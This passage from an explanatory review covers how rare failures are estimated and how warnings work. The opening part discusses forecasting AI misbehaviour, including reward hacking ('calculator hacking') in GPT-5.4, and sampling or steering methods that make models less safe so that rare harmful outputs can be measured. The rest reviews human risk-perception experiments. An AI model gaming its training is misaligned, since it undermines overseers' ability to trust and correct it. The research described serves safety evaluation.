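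Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

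The forecasts were less impressive when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a record from one version can be a good guide to common misbehaviour in the next. But the largest error was a 21-fold underestimate. The researchers expected calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training process, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and it occurred in 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real environment.

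The method can miss rare harms. Before the GPT-5.4 analysis, Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without a case can rule out rates above this. At that rate, a billion conversations would still include 30,000 cases. They write that traditional stress tests remain crucial for rare risks. Gradual deployment therefore provides good evidence about frequent misbehaviour but little about a failure that might happen only once.

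### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from a safe record if they also measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by asking a model the same question many times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question it refuses to answer 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. The share of harmful answers, called the question's elicitation probability, can reveal danger in questions whose first answers were all safe.

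Most of the risk comes from the few questions most likely to elicit a harmful answer, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises predictably as the number of questions grows. In a simplified, invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 questions gets one 10 times as often. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent shrank to three quarters of its size when the number of questions rose tenfold. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for 10,000 questions and −1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about 2% of the time, although a tester with 1,000 questions might never have seen one.

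The actual method fits this pattern to the ten highest values in the test. Jones and colleagues tried it on questions written by another model about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were also accurate for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, but the researchers warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

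They tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many questions as they started with, and did not study what happens when real users ask different kinds of questions from testers. They suggest the method could extend to billions of questions, but that extrapolates beyond their data. The forecasts are also sensitive to which questions are in the test.

Later researchers have focused on measuring very small probabilities for a single question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, without special wording to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

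Angell and colleagues avoided sampling so many answers by altering the model's internal activity to make it less safe, then correcting for the change. If the altered model was 100 times more likely than the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counted as one hundredth of a case. This let them estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. They also found harmless-looking changes in a question's wording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

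Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by changing the model's weights instead. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and chose events whose probability they could check independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, 128 samples gave estimates typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, devote more of their samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the harmful event, which avoids building a second model.

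These methods could help with the second row of the Bayesian table, since a tester might detect a one-in-a-million defect without a million trials. But researchers must specify in advance the failure they are looking for and the questions that might cause it, so the methods cannot find a defect that appears only in conditions nobody has thought to test.

Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session with an AI system will contain a kind of failure that has not appeared before. When testers keep finding new kinds, more probably remain, and the chance falls as new kinds stop appearing. The procedure lets testers decide after every session whether to stop testing, without weakening the statistical guarantee.

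One statistical method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. The guarantee holds only if later sessions resemble the tested ones or differ from them in a known way. Even if testers never saw a failure, by the rule of three they would need about 3 million sessions to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of failure in a session was below one in a million.

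## Warnings given before and after safe experience

People often receive a warning about something they have already done many times without harm. Merck's painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for almost three years, and millions of people were taking it daily, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a warning about heart attacks to its label in April 2002. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) used five laboratory studies to test whether people act on such a warning whenever it arrives, as policy makers tend to assume.

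In the first study, 62 students chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw what the chosen button paid each time. One button always paid $0.10. The other paid $0.13 but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $15 loss on each press. The researchers randomly chose who would read a warning before the first round and who would read it after round 50. The warning gave the exact size and probability of the loss and said that there was no other way to lose money. Students warned after round 50 also read that the risk had been there from the start.

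The important comparison is between the two groups' choices in rounds 51 to 100. By then, everyone had read the same warning and had 50 rounds of experience. The researchers left out the four students who lost the $15 because they wanted to study the large majority of people who never experience the harm a warning describes.

### Why the order should not matter

Someone who followed Bayes' rule would reach the same estimate whether the warning came before or after the safe experience. The rule multiplies the odds of an event by one factor for each piece of evidence, and the product is the same whichever factor comes first.

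Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that a button carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a large loss each round, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The student also thinks a warning is nine times as likely to appear if the button is risky. A warning raises the 10% to 50%. Fifty safe rounds then lower this only to 49%, because a risky button produces no loss in 50 rounds 95% of the time. If the safe rounds come first, they lower the 10% to 9.6%, and the warning then raises it to the same 49%.

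Psychological research suggests that a warning's effect depends on whether it comes before or after safe experience, but it supports predictions that either order works better. People often give extra weight to what they learned most recently, which would favor a late warning. But they also remember the first items on a list especially well, and their early impressions affect what they do next, which would favor an early one.

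### Early warnings had more effect

In the first study, the late group chose the risky button 84% of the time before reading the warning and about 63% of the time after. The early group chose it 44% of the time in those later rounds. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant. If the timing of the warning had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

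The hot-stove effect may also have contributed, because the early group mostly avoided the risky button and saw fewer of its 13-cent payoffs. The researchers therefore gave everyone full feedback in the second study, and the gap between the groups widened.

Leaving out the students who lost $15 could also have distorted the first result, since those who pressed the risky button most often were the most likely to lose. The late group pressed it more, so leaving them out probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. In the third study, the researchers told participants about any losses only at the end, so they could include everyone in the analysis. The delay also made the task more like a health risk, where the harm may come long after the choice.

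| Study | What students saw after each choice | Students | Risky choices in rounds 51–100, early warning | Risky choices in rounds 51–100, late warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chosen button's payoff | 62 | 44% | About 63% |
| 2 | Both buttons' payoffs | 67 | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | Both buttons' payoffs, with any loss of $15 held back until the end | 46 | 46% | 71% |

The differences in the second and third studies were statistically significant, although each group contained only about 20 to 35 students.

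### Greater weight or habit

An early warning might work because students give it more weight for coming first, or because it leads them to start with the safe button and then keep choosing it out of habit.

The students tended to repeat their choices. In the second half of the three studies, students who had avoided the risky button in their last five choices chose it next about 21% of the time. Those who had chosen it all five times chose it again about 86% of the time. These figures account for some students liking risk more than others.

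To separate habit from the weight of the warning, Barron and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 8,300 choices in those rounds. The model gives each student a constant leaning towards one button and adds the effect of the last five choices. The late group's average leaning towards the risky button was about 7 percentage points higher than the other group's, whereas habit alone would have left the two equal. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to a warning carrying more weight when it comes first.

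They then used the model to calculate how much each cause contributed to the gap between the groups over time. In round 51, habit from the first half accounted for about 80% of the gap, but its effect faded quickly as students made new choices. The leaning's effect grew, because each extra risky choice made another more likely. Over all 50 rounds, the leaning accounted for 71% or 90% of the gap, depending on how the model represented habit.

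This division is less certain than the gap itself, because the model assumes that habit depends only on the last five choices. The late group had spent 50 rounds with a button that seemed to have no drawback. If that gave them a lasting liking for the button, the model would count this as part of their leaning, and the researchers would wrongly attribute it to the weight of the warning.

The researchers also considered whether the late group had become so used to earning 13 cents that 10 cents felt like a loss. When they added this idea to prospect theory, it could explain a difference of at most about 10 points between students who had mostly chosen the risky button and those who had mostly avoided it. The actual difference was six to nine times as large.

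### Warnings to people who only watch

If a warning carries more weight simply because it comes first, it should also affect people who are only watching. In the fourth study, 60 students spent the first 50 rounds pressing a button that showed what both options would have paid, with no money at stake, and then made 50 real choices. The early group read the warning before watching, and the late group read it just before their first real choice.

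The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. The early group chose the risky option 77% of the time, far more than the early groups in the first three studies. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning has an advantage only if people are making decisions when they read it. They suggest that sex education should start at about the age when teenagers begin to face decisions about sex. They also cite research by Downs and colleagues on an interactive DVD that asked teenage girls what they would do in various situations. The DVD reduced risky behaviour and sexually transmitted infections more than a book with the same information.

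A null result from 60 students is weak evidence, and a larger set of experiments did find an effect. *Better early than never* reports three experiments in which 1,037 people learned about risky options from descriptions, from samples of outcomes, or from both. Descriptions influenced people more when they came before the samples than after. When the description came first, seeing the rare event in the sample did not affect people's choices.

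Other experiments suggest that the best time for a warning depends on whether people can see what the option they didn't choose would have paid. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2021), in *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice*, varied when people received descriptions during a repeated-choice task. Descriptions had more effect on people with little experience of the task, as the 2008 studies suggest. But when people could also see the other option's payoff, descriptions had more effect on those with longer experience. This conflicts with the second and third studies of 2008, in which students saw both payoffs and the early warning worked better.

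A rare event can even have more influence on people's choices if they learn what it was worth only after seeing it. Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues, in *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*, asked students to direct an on-screen robot to draw red and blue balls from two boxes. Only the blue balls were worth money. Some students saw the value of each blue ball as they drew it, while others learned it only when they had to choose a box.

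Across four experiments with 489 students, those who learned the values late took more risks. The researchers fitted prospect theory to the choices and found that these students overweighted rare events, while the others gave them roughly their true weight. Every student saw outcomes in exactly their true proportions, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. All the gambles involved gains, so the experiments do not show what would happen with a rare harm, such as whether people become more worried when they learn that a small malfunction they saw last year was nearly a disaster.

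### Whether the late group was wrong

The late group in the 2008 studies took more risks than the early group, but that does not mean they chose badly. The risky button paid 11.5 cents per press on average and the safe one paid 10, so someone who cared only about average earnings should have ignored the warning, whenever it came. Over 100 presses, the risky button gave about a 90% chance of earning $13 and about a 9% chance of losing $15 once and finishing about $2 down, while the safe button paid $10 for certain.

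In the fifth study, the researchers gave 50 students a full description of both options before they saw any outcomes. Some had to choose one option for all 100 plays, and 28% of them chose the risky one. The others could divide the plays between the two options, but only one student did, and on average this group gave 24% of the plays to the risky option.

Barron and colleagues conclude that early warnings bring people closer to what they would choose with full information. But the fully informed students were deciding from description and may have overweighted the rare loss, so their caution may be a poor standard for judging the group warned late. The researchers argue that people usually come closer to maximising their average earnings when they choose for many plays at once, so 28% is probably the most risk the students wanted. This is reasonable, but it assumes that choosing for many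 plays at once removes most of the overweighting.

The researchers note that losing $15 is neither catastrophic nor dreadful. Applying their results to disasters is an extrapolation, and when the risk is a real disaster, the safe option might have the better average outcome.

### Warnings about drugs, downloads and faulty products

Some field data fit the same pattern. Cisapride, a drug for digestive problems, went on sale in the United States in 1993 and had about 5 million users by 1995. After reports of 61 incidents, four of them fatal, the FDA ordered a prominent label warning about patients who should not take it. Smalley and colleagues (2000), cited by Barron and colleagues, found that after the warning, use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users.

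This comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because repeat users differ from first-time users in other ways:

- Repeat users may have known that the drug relieved their symptoms, so they had more to lose by stopping.
- People who reacted badly may already have stopped taking it, so those who remained could really have been at lower risk.
- Doctors may find it easier to choose another drug for a new patient than to change a treatment that seems to be working.
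- The warning was about particular groups of patients, so many repeat users may have had no reason to stop.

Because of the second difference, a personal safe record can sometimes be informative about health. Everyone in the laboratory faced the same 1 in 1,000 risk, but people's bodies differ, so a patient who has taken a drug safely for years has learned something about their own risk. People may still conclude too much from a safe record. The 2008 paper cites evidence that some people who have unprotected sex without a pregnancy come to believe they are infertile.

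In the second half of 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America sued 261 people for sharing music illegally, and downloading fell by 14%. The average number of files per user rose from 59 to 63, which suggests that the people who stopped were light users. Heavy users had the most experience of downloading without being caught, but they may also have cared more about music or been more willing to take risks.

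Response rates to product recalls are often as low as 5% to 10%, and they fall the longer people have owned the product. One study found this decline even after accounting for the product's lifespan and how easily the manufacturer could contact its owners. Safe use may be part of the reason, although owners may also feel that an old product is not worth returning.

### Accurate odds followed by feedback

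Students in the first four studies of 2008 learned the ordinary payoffs from experience and read a description only of the loss. A more complete description might protect people better against the effect of safe outcomes. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* reports that the description–experience gap for rare outcomes disappeared when the researchers told people that outcomes they had not seen were possible.

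Erev describes a 2017 experiment he ran with colleagues in which people knew the exact odds but still changed their choices after feedback. Participants chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average. One randomly selected choice determined their payment in shekels. During the first five rounds, they saw no outcomes and chose the gamble 49% of the time. From the sixth round on, they saw the outcomes of both options. After five rounds of this feedback, they chose the gamble 65% of the time.

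Participants already knew the odds, so the outcomes gave them no new information about them. The gamble had a 77% chance of producing no loss in the first five rounds of feedback, so most participants had probably seen no loss when their choices shifted. The near-even split at the start means that the description had not made people particularly cautious in this problem, and it did not stop them from taking more risks once they started to see outcomes.

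### When descriptions contradict experience

Erev's experiment doesn't show whether people continued to use the description at all, because it has no comparison group without a description. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez concluded in 2011 that people neglect descriptions when they also have experience. Their participants had both but underweighted rare events, as people do when they learn only from experience.

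In *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016) disagreed with this conclusion. An accurate description gives people the same information as their experience, so it may affect their thinking without changing their choices. They therefore tested the effect of inaccurate descriptions.

People recruited online chose 100 times between a sure 2 points and a gamble that paid 4, 5 or 6 points or nothing. After each choice, they saw what both options paid. Some people had unlabelled buttons, some had accurate labels, and some had labels that gave the wrong probability for the gamble. The instructions explained that the frequency they experienced might differ from the one on the label. The table shows how often people chose the gamble in the last 20 rounds.

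| Gamble's prize | Actual chance of winning | Chance on the wrong label | No label | Accurate label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80% | 20% | 90% | 94% | 80% |
| 5 points | 20% | 80% | 16% | 21% | 31% |
| 6 points | 80% | 40% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 6 points | 40% | 80% | 52% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 points | 40% | 20% | 37% | 41% | 26% |
| 4 points | 20% | 40% | 11% | 15% | 10% |

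Accurate labels changed choices by no more than 8 percentage points, which may be why Lejarraga and Gonzalez saw so little effect. Wrong labels moved choices towards what the label implied in four of the six gambles, even after 80 rounds of contrary evidence. In the other two, experience strongly favoured one option. In one of these, people chose between a sure 2 points and an 80% chance of 6 points, which is worth 4.8 points on average, and nearly everyone took the gamble regardless of the label.

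Weiss-Cohen and colleagues conclude that experience influences people more than descriptions do, but that people still take descriptions into account. Their models predicted choices better when they included the description as well as experience. A description therefore seems to matter most when experience has not already made the choice obvious. Barron and colleagues similarly expect the timing of a warning to matter less when people can easily tell which option they prefer.

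People in the 2016 experiments had good reason to trust their experience over the labels, because 100 rounds are enough to distinguish a 20% chance from an 80% chance. Students in the 2008 studies had no such reason, because 50 safe rounds are what they should expect to see if the warning of a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss is true. People may still think a safe record contradicts the warning, and discount the warning as they would a false label. This is an inference from two different sets of experiments, and the 2008 studies did not measure how likely students thought the loss was.

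### Choosing between a familiar option and a described one

People often have experience of one option and only a description of another. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, give the example of a patient who can keep taking a familiar medicine or switch to one described in a leaflet. If the gap applied to each option separately, the patient would weigh a rare side effect more heavily for the new medicine than for the old one.

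To test this, the researchers asked 219 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Some students read descriptions of both gambles, some sampled outcomes from both, and the rest read about one and sampled the other. The researchers then fitted prospect theory's weighting formula to the choices, using the frequencies students had seen for the sampled gambles.

The students who sampled both gambles overweighted rare events more than those who read about both, the reverse of the usual gap. The fitted value of g was 0.62 for the first group and 0.81 for the second, so a 10% chance counted as about 18% and 14%, respectively. The researchers think the gap reversed because their students drew unusually large samples and mostly chose between two risky gambles, for which the usual gap is small.

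Among students who read about one gamble and sampled the other, the weights for the two gambles did not differ reliably. A model with the same weights for both gambles predicted their choices better than one with separate weights. The students showed no general preference for the described or the sampled gamble. They drew a median of 19 outcomes from the sampled gamble, compared with 13 per gamble among students who sampled both.

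In an initial experiment with 246 people, Tiede and colleagues found the usual gap, as people who sampled both gambles overweighted rare events less than those who read about both. Once again, people who read about one gamble and sampled the other treated rare events the same way in both. This suggests that people use a common standard when they compare a described option with a familiar one, so a rare risk of the new medicine need not seem larger just because the patient read about it.

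The experiments do not show how people respond to a warning about something they already use, because the described gamble and the sampled gamble were separate options. The Vioxx warning was about a drug that patients had already been taking safely.

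## Risk summaries, cumulative odds and simulated disasters

A single warning has less effect on people who have already faced a risk without harm, so authorities often publish regular reports instead, such as maps of road accidents or online lists of terrorist attacks. They assume these reports lead people to take fewer risks, but some field evidence suggests otherwise. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, house sales indicated that new buyers lowered their assessment of the risk as the location and rate of earthquakes became better known.

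The usual explanation is that buyers had overestimated the risk before the earthquake, and the information corrected their mistake. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell's *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2015) tested whether regular reports can make people take more risks even when they know the odds from the start.

### Summaries that backfire

In the first experiment, 89 students at the University of Essex saw two areas on a screen, each with 130 plots. In each of 200 rounds they clicked on a plot and lost some money. A plot in the safe area cost 2 pence, with a 1 in 200 chance of costing 8 instead. A plot in the risky area cost 1 penny, with a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200. The average loss was about 2 pence in both areas. The odds stayed on the screen throughout.

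The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. One group saw only what their own plot had cost. After every second round, the second group also saw what one randomly chosen plot in each area had cost, and the third saw a count of the results from all 130 plots in each area.

The full reports raised the share of risky choices by 34% compared with no reports, and the single random reports raised it by 39%. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not.

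Both prospect theory and the sampling-error account predict the opposite, because the full reports describe rare losses that students would seldom see for themselves. Someone who clicked in the risky area for all 200 rounds had a 37% chance of never losing 200 pence. About 48% of the full reports would have included at least one such loss, so students who received them would have read about it dozens of times.

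Yechiam and colleagues suggest that this result occurs because people count good and bad outcomes instead of averaging them. If one risky plot out of 130 loses 200 pence, the average loss in that area is about 2.5 pence, which is worse than in the safe area, but the other 129 plots did better than the safe ones. After this report, a student who averages would prefer the safe area, while one who counts would still prefer the risky area. The risky area looked better in the single random reports 199 times out of 200.

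This explanation draws on work by the psychologist William Estes, who found in 1976 that people preferred an option that had won 100 times out of 200 to one that had won 75 times out of 100. The first option had more wins but a lower win rate.

The researchers also checked whether students took more risks because they thought a reported loss made another one less likely. Students took slightly less risk after a report that included a large loss, but the difference was only marginally significant. Reports of two or more losses had about the same effect as reports of one. Students seem to have noticed whether any plot had suffered a large loss but paid little attention to how many had.

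The reports did not make students more willing to take risks in general. In a second task, where the risky area cost 3 pence half the time and 1 penny otherwise, the reports made no significant difference.

The next two experiments, at Indiana University, made the risky area harder to reach and described only the risky area's results, so students could not compare the two areas plot by plot. Students had to make their first nine choices in the safe area. The third experiment also raised the rare loss to 300 cents, which made the risky area about 25% worse on average.

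| Experiment | Students | Rounds | Average loss, safe area | Average loss, risky area | Increase in risky choices, full reports | Increase in risky choices, one random report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 200 | 2.03 pence | 2.00 pence | 34% | 39% |
| 2 | 93 | 200 | 2.03 cents | 2.00 cents | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 70 | 400 | 2.03 cents | 2.50 cents | 16% | 22% |

The increases were smaller in the two later experiments, and the overall effect in each was only marginally significant. When Yechiam and colleagues combined the first 200 rounds of both, the two kinds of report raised risky choices by 19% and 20%, both significant increases over no reports. The experiments therefore point reasonably consistently towards reports backfiring, but the evidence is not strong outside the first experiment.

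The extra risk did not increase students' losses on average in the first two experiments. It was a mistake only in the third, for anyone who wanted to lose as little as possible. All participants also had experience of their own, so the results do not show how people would respond to reports alone. The groups already differed in the first 25 rounds of the first two experiments, which suggests that the effect needs little experience.

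### Disasters in simulated villages

Newell, Rakow, Yechiam and a colleague studied the question with simulated natural disasters in a 2016 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. Newell describes the experiment in an article for UNSW, his university. In each of 400 rounds, participants, mostly students, chose a house in one of three villages and earned points for living there. One village never had a disaster but earned them few points. Another had disasters in about 10 of every 100 rounds, each damaging only a few houses. The third had a disaster in about 1 of every 100 rounds, but it damaged most of the village.

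In *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022), the frequent disasters damaged about 9% of the houses and the rare ones about 90%, so the risk to any one house was 0.9% per round in both risky villages. A house in the safe village earned 10 points per round. A house in either risky village earned about 15 in an ordinary round, but its occupant lost about 541 if a disaster damaged it, so the average was almost exactly 10. In half of the rounds the loss was about 819 points, which lowered the average in the risky villages to about 7.5. Participants could read all the risks on the screen.

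Newell and his colleagues varied what people learned about disasters. Some participants heard only about damage to their own house, some about damage anywhere in their village, and some about damage in either risky village. Those with the most information chose the risky villages more often. According to Newell, news from every village reinforced the impression that nothing bad happens most of the time. He compares such people to someone who accepts a rare risk of flooding in return for living by the sea.

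In 2019, some of the same researchers published a registered attempt to replicate this finding, with the methods and analysis fixed before data collection. It had 242 participants, twice as many as the two original experiments had in the groups it compared. Liang and colleagues report that it did not find the predicted increase in risky choices when people received news from all the villages. The original result may have been a chance finding or an overestimate of a small effect.

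The replication weakens the case that news of distant disasters makes people settle in dangerous places, though it doesn't directly contradict the experiments with plots, since the two tasks differed in many ways. The field evidence is also ambiguous. After the 2011 Tohoku tsunami in Japan, residents of areas it had not affected raised the wave height at which they thought evacuation was warranted. They may have been comparing ordinary waves with an extraordinary one, which they could do without counting safe days.

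### What people do after a simulated disaster

The village experiments also show how people respond immediately after a loss. Liang and colleagues combined seven data sets, including the replication, with a total of 841 participants. Disasters damaged the houses of 681 participants a total of 1,611 times. Moving house cost about 2 to 9 points.

Of the participants who experienced a disaster, 70% moved house in the round after their first one. Where they went depended on the kind of disaster. The table uses the researchers' counts.

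| What people did in the round after their first disaster | Large, rare disaster (404 people) | Small, frequent disaster (277 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the safe village | 31% | 21% |
| Moved to the other risky village | 21% | 7% |
| Moved to another house in the same village | 22% | 35% |
| Stayed in the same house | 26% | 37% |

About half of those who suffered a large disaster left the village, compared with 28% of those who suffered a small one, although each house faced the same risk in both villages. People seem to have reacted to the scale of the damage as well as to their own loss. Many of the moves did not change the risk, because people spent points to move to another house in the same village or from one risky village to the other.

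Seeing a disaster damage other people's houses had much less effect on whether people moved than suffering one. The share of people who moved rose by 53 percentage points after a large disaster damaged their own house, and by 14 points after one damaged only their neighbours' houses. For small disasters, the increases were 45 and 8 points. A disaster in another village produced no reliable change.

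The reaction was also brief. The share of people moving fell from 70% in the first round after a disaster to 25% in the second and 20% in the third. Among the 261 people who suffered at least three disasters, about a fifth moved to the safe village after each one, but anyone who moved there before their last disaster must have later returned to a risky village. This group was unusual, since people who suffered more disasters had also chosen risky villages more often throughout. Liang and colleagues suggest that reading how rare disasters were may have reassured people and encouraged them to return. They could not test this, because every participant saw the same odds.

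Newell advises people who communicate risks to emphasise how disasters add up. A phrase such as "one-in-100-year event" may lead people to think that another disaster will not occur for 99 years. He suggests telling them, for example, how many major floods happened between 1900 and 1949 and how many between 1950 and 2000. The village experiments did not test this advice.

### Odds added up over several years

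Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested a similar idea using probabilities. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. Researchers call combining many small exposures in this way "broad bracketing". A homeowner may dismiss a 1% annual risk but take the equivalent 26% risk over 30 years seriously.

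Chaudhry and colleagues ran six online experiments. In the first, 1,076 people received $95 in each of 15 rounds and chose between a sure loss of 45 cents and a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read that the chance of a loss was 1% per play, and the other half read that the chance of at least one loss in 30 plays was 26%. After each round, everyone learned whether the gamble had produced a loss, even if they had chosen the sure loss. The researchers paid about one participant in 100 based on a randomly chosen round.

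The other experiments presented the sure loss as the price of flood insurance. The table shows how much more often people chose the sure loss in the first round when they read the 30-year odds (30-play odds in the first experiment).

| Experiment | People | Chose the sure loss with one-year odds | Increase with 30-year odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with no mention of floods | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 points |
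| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, for people in flood-prone US counties | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 points |

The effect mostly lasted for all 15 rounds, even though most participants saw no loss or only one. The strongest sign of a decline was in the second experiment, where the difference shrank by about 0.3 points per round, but this was only marginally significant. Other studies had found that people neglect descriptions once they have experience, but the researchers had predicted that this effect would last. Because the 15 rounds took only minutes, the experiments cannot show whether the effect would last through years without a flood.

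The effect was smallest among people in flood-prone counties, 37% of whom had experienced a flood disaster and 55% of whom had bought flood insurance at some time. More of them chose insurance whichever odds they read, which left fewer people to persuade. They were also the only group in which a simulated flood temporarily cancelled the effect. In the next round, some insured people dropped their coverage, perhaps because they thought another flood was unlikely so soon, and more of those who had read the 30-year odds had coverage to drop.

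### Which period to choose

The 26% figure might persuade people because they misread it, for instance as the chance of a flood in the next round. To test this, the researchers gave some people in the flood-prone counties both the one-year and the 30-year odds. Averaged over all rounds, these people bought insurance 68% of the time, 3 points more than people given only the one-year odds and about 2 points less than people given only the 30-year odds. Misreading therefore explains at most part of the effect. People who know both figures still find the longer-term one relevant, although differences this small are hard to measure precisely.

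In the fifth experiment, 1,081 people read the odds of a flood over one of five periods. Compared with the one-year odds, the 5-year odds raised the share buying insurance by 14 percentage points, the 10-year odds by 16, and the 30-year and 200-year odds by about 17. The differences among the longer periods were not significant, although the chance of at least one flood rises from about 5% in 5 years to 87% in 200, so people were clearly not responding to the size of the number alone.

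The sixth experiment varied the probability and the period independently. Each of its 2,303 participants read a chance of 1%, 10%, 26%, 63% or 87% over either 10 or 200 years, then chose once whether to buy insurance. Each additional percentage point raised the share buying insurance by about 0.4 percentage points when the period was 10 years, but by only about 0.2 when it was 200. People partly understood that the same chance over a longer period means a smaller annual risk.

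Short periods have a drawback too. Some people who had read the 5-year or 10-year odds dropped their insurance once that many rounds had passed, as if the danger were over, even though the annual risk of a flood had not changed.

Cumulative odds may work better than regular reports because they make the loss seem less rare. Each report on the 130 plots mostly described plots where nothing bad had happened. In the same task, the chance of losing 200 pence at least once in 200 rounds was 63%, so stating this figure would have focused the message on the loss. Nobody compared the two formats within one experiment, so this explanation is an inference from studies that differed in many other ways.

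Cumulative odds help less as the annual risk gets smaller. A 0.1% annual risk becomes 1% over 10 years, and fewer than 40% of people bought insurance when they read that figure in the sixth experiment. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest presenting such a risk as 18% over 200 years, though they warn that people may disregard very long periods. Even over 200 years, a catastrophe with an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of happening. The calculation also requires a known probability that stays the same from year to year, which an unprecedented disaster does not have.

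Buying insurance also may not have been the better choice for everyone who did so. In most of the experiments, insurance cost as much as the average loss, so someone who cared only about average earnings had no reason to prefer either option. Chaudhry and colleagues showed that seeing cumulative odds changes people's choices, but not that it improves their understanding of the risk.

### Learning from simulated outcomes

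Simulations are meant to improve understanding by letting people see many possible outcomes in a short time. Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer found in 2011 that people judged probabilities more accurately after sampling simulated outcomes. In a 2022 study of painkillers, a simulation also helped people judge opioid risks more precisely.

People who judge a risk more accurately are not always more cautious. In a series of experiments published in 2013, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley asked people to divide money between a safe investment and a stock fund. Some used a simulator that drew possible results one after another and added each to a graph. Compared with people who used other formats, they felt better informed and more confident, saw less risk in the stock fund and put more money into it. In another experiment, with 535 people, simulated experience also led people to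 take more financial risk without regretting it. Seeing a representative set of outcomes can justifiably calm people who start out too afraid of a risk.

Researchers later repeated the comparison in four experiments with 3,804 people and did not find these benefits. Participants invested over 20 periods instead of once. In the first experiment, people who used the simulator put 53% of their money into the stock and people who read a description put in 51%, and the groups did not differ in how risky they thought the stock was or how well informed they felt. Clearer instructions and higher payments did not change the result in two follow-up experiments.

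In the second experiment, which is more relevant to disasters, the stock had a 2% chance in each period of a crash that destroyed about 70% of its value, which made the safe investment slightly better on average. Participants who had used the simulator put 56% of their money into the stock, compared with 47% for those who had read a description. Among people who had invested for 20 periods before using either format, the figures were 48% and 40%. The description therefore made participants more cautious about a rare crash, although the groups did not differ in their first investment after using the formats.

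A simulator can have the same sampling problem as ordinary life, because 100 draws will usually miss a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The designer can avoid this by showing thousands of outcomes, making the rare event appear as often as its probability implies, or stating its probability alongside the simulation.

Immersive simulations instead show people what a disaster would be like, which is close to what Weber proposed for climate change. Liang and colleagues cite a 2022 Dutch study by Jantsje Mol, Wouter Botzen and Julia Blasch, in which experiencing a flood in virtual reality encouraged people to spend more on flood insurance in later simulations. Because these choices were simulated, the result does not establish that the same people would buy insurance for their own homes. A realistic simulated flood also doesn't show people how often floods happen, and it could make someone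 who already overestimates the risk more worried than they should be.

### Planted threats and drills

Airport security staff may search bags for years without finding a bomb. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers who searched cluttered images missed about 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Airport X-ray operators look for far rarer targets, so many airports use software that adds pictures of weapons to the images of real bags and then tells the operator that the weapon was not real.

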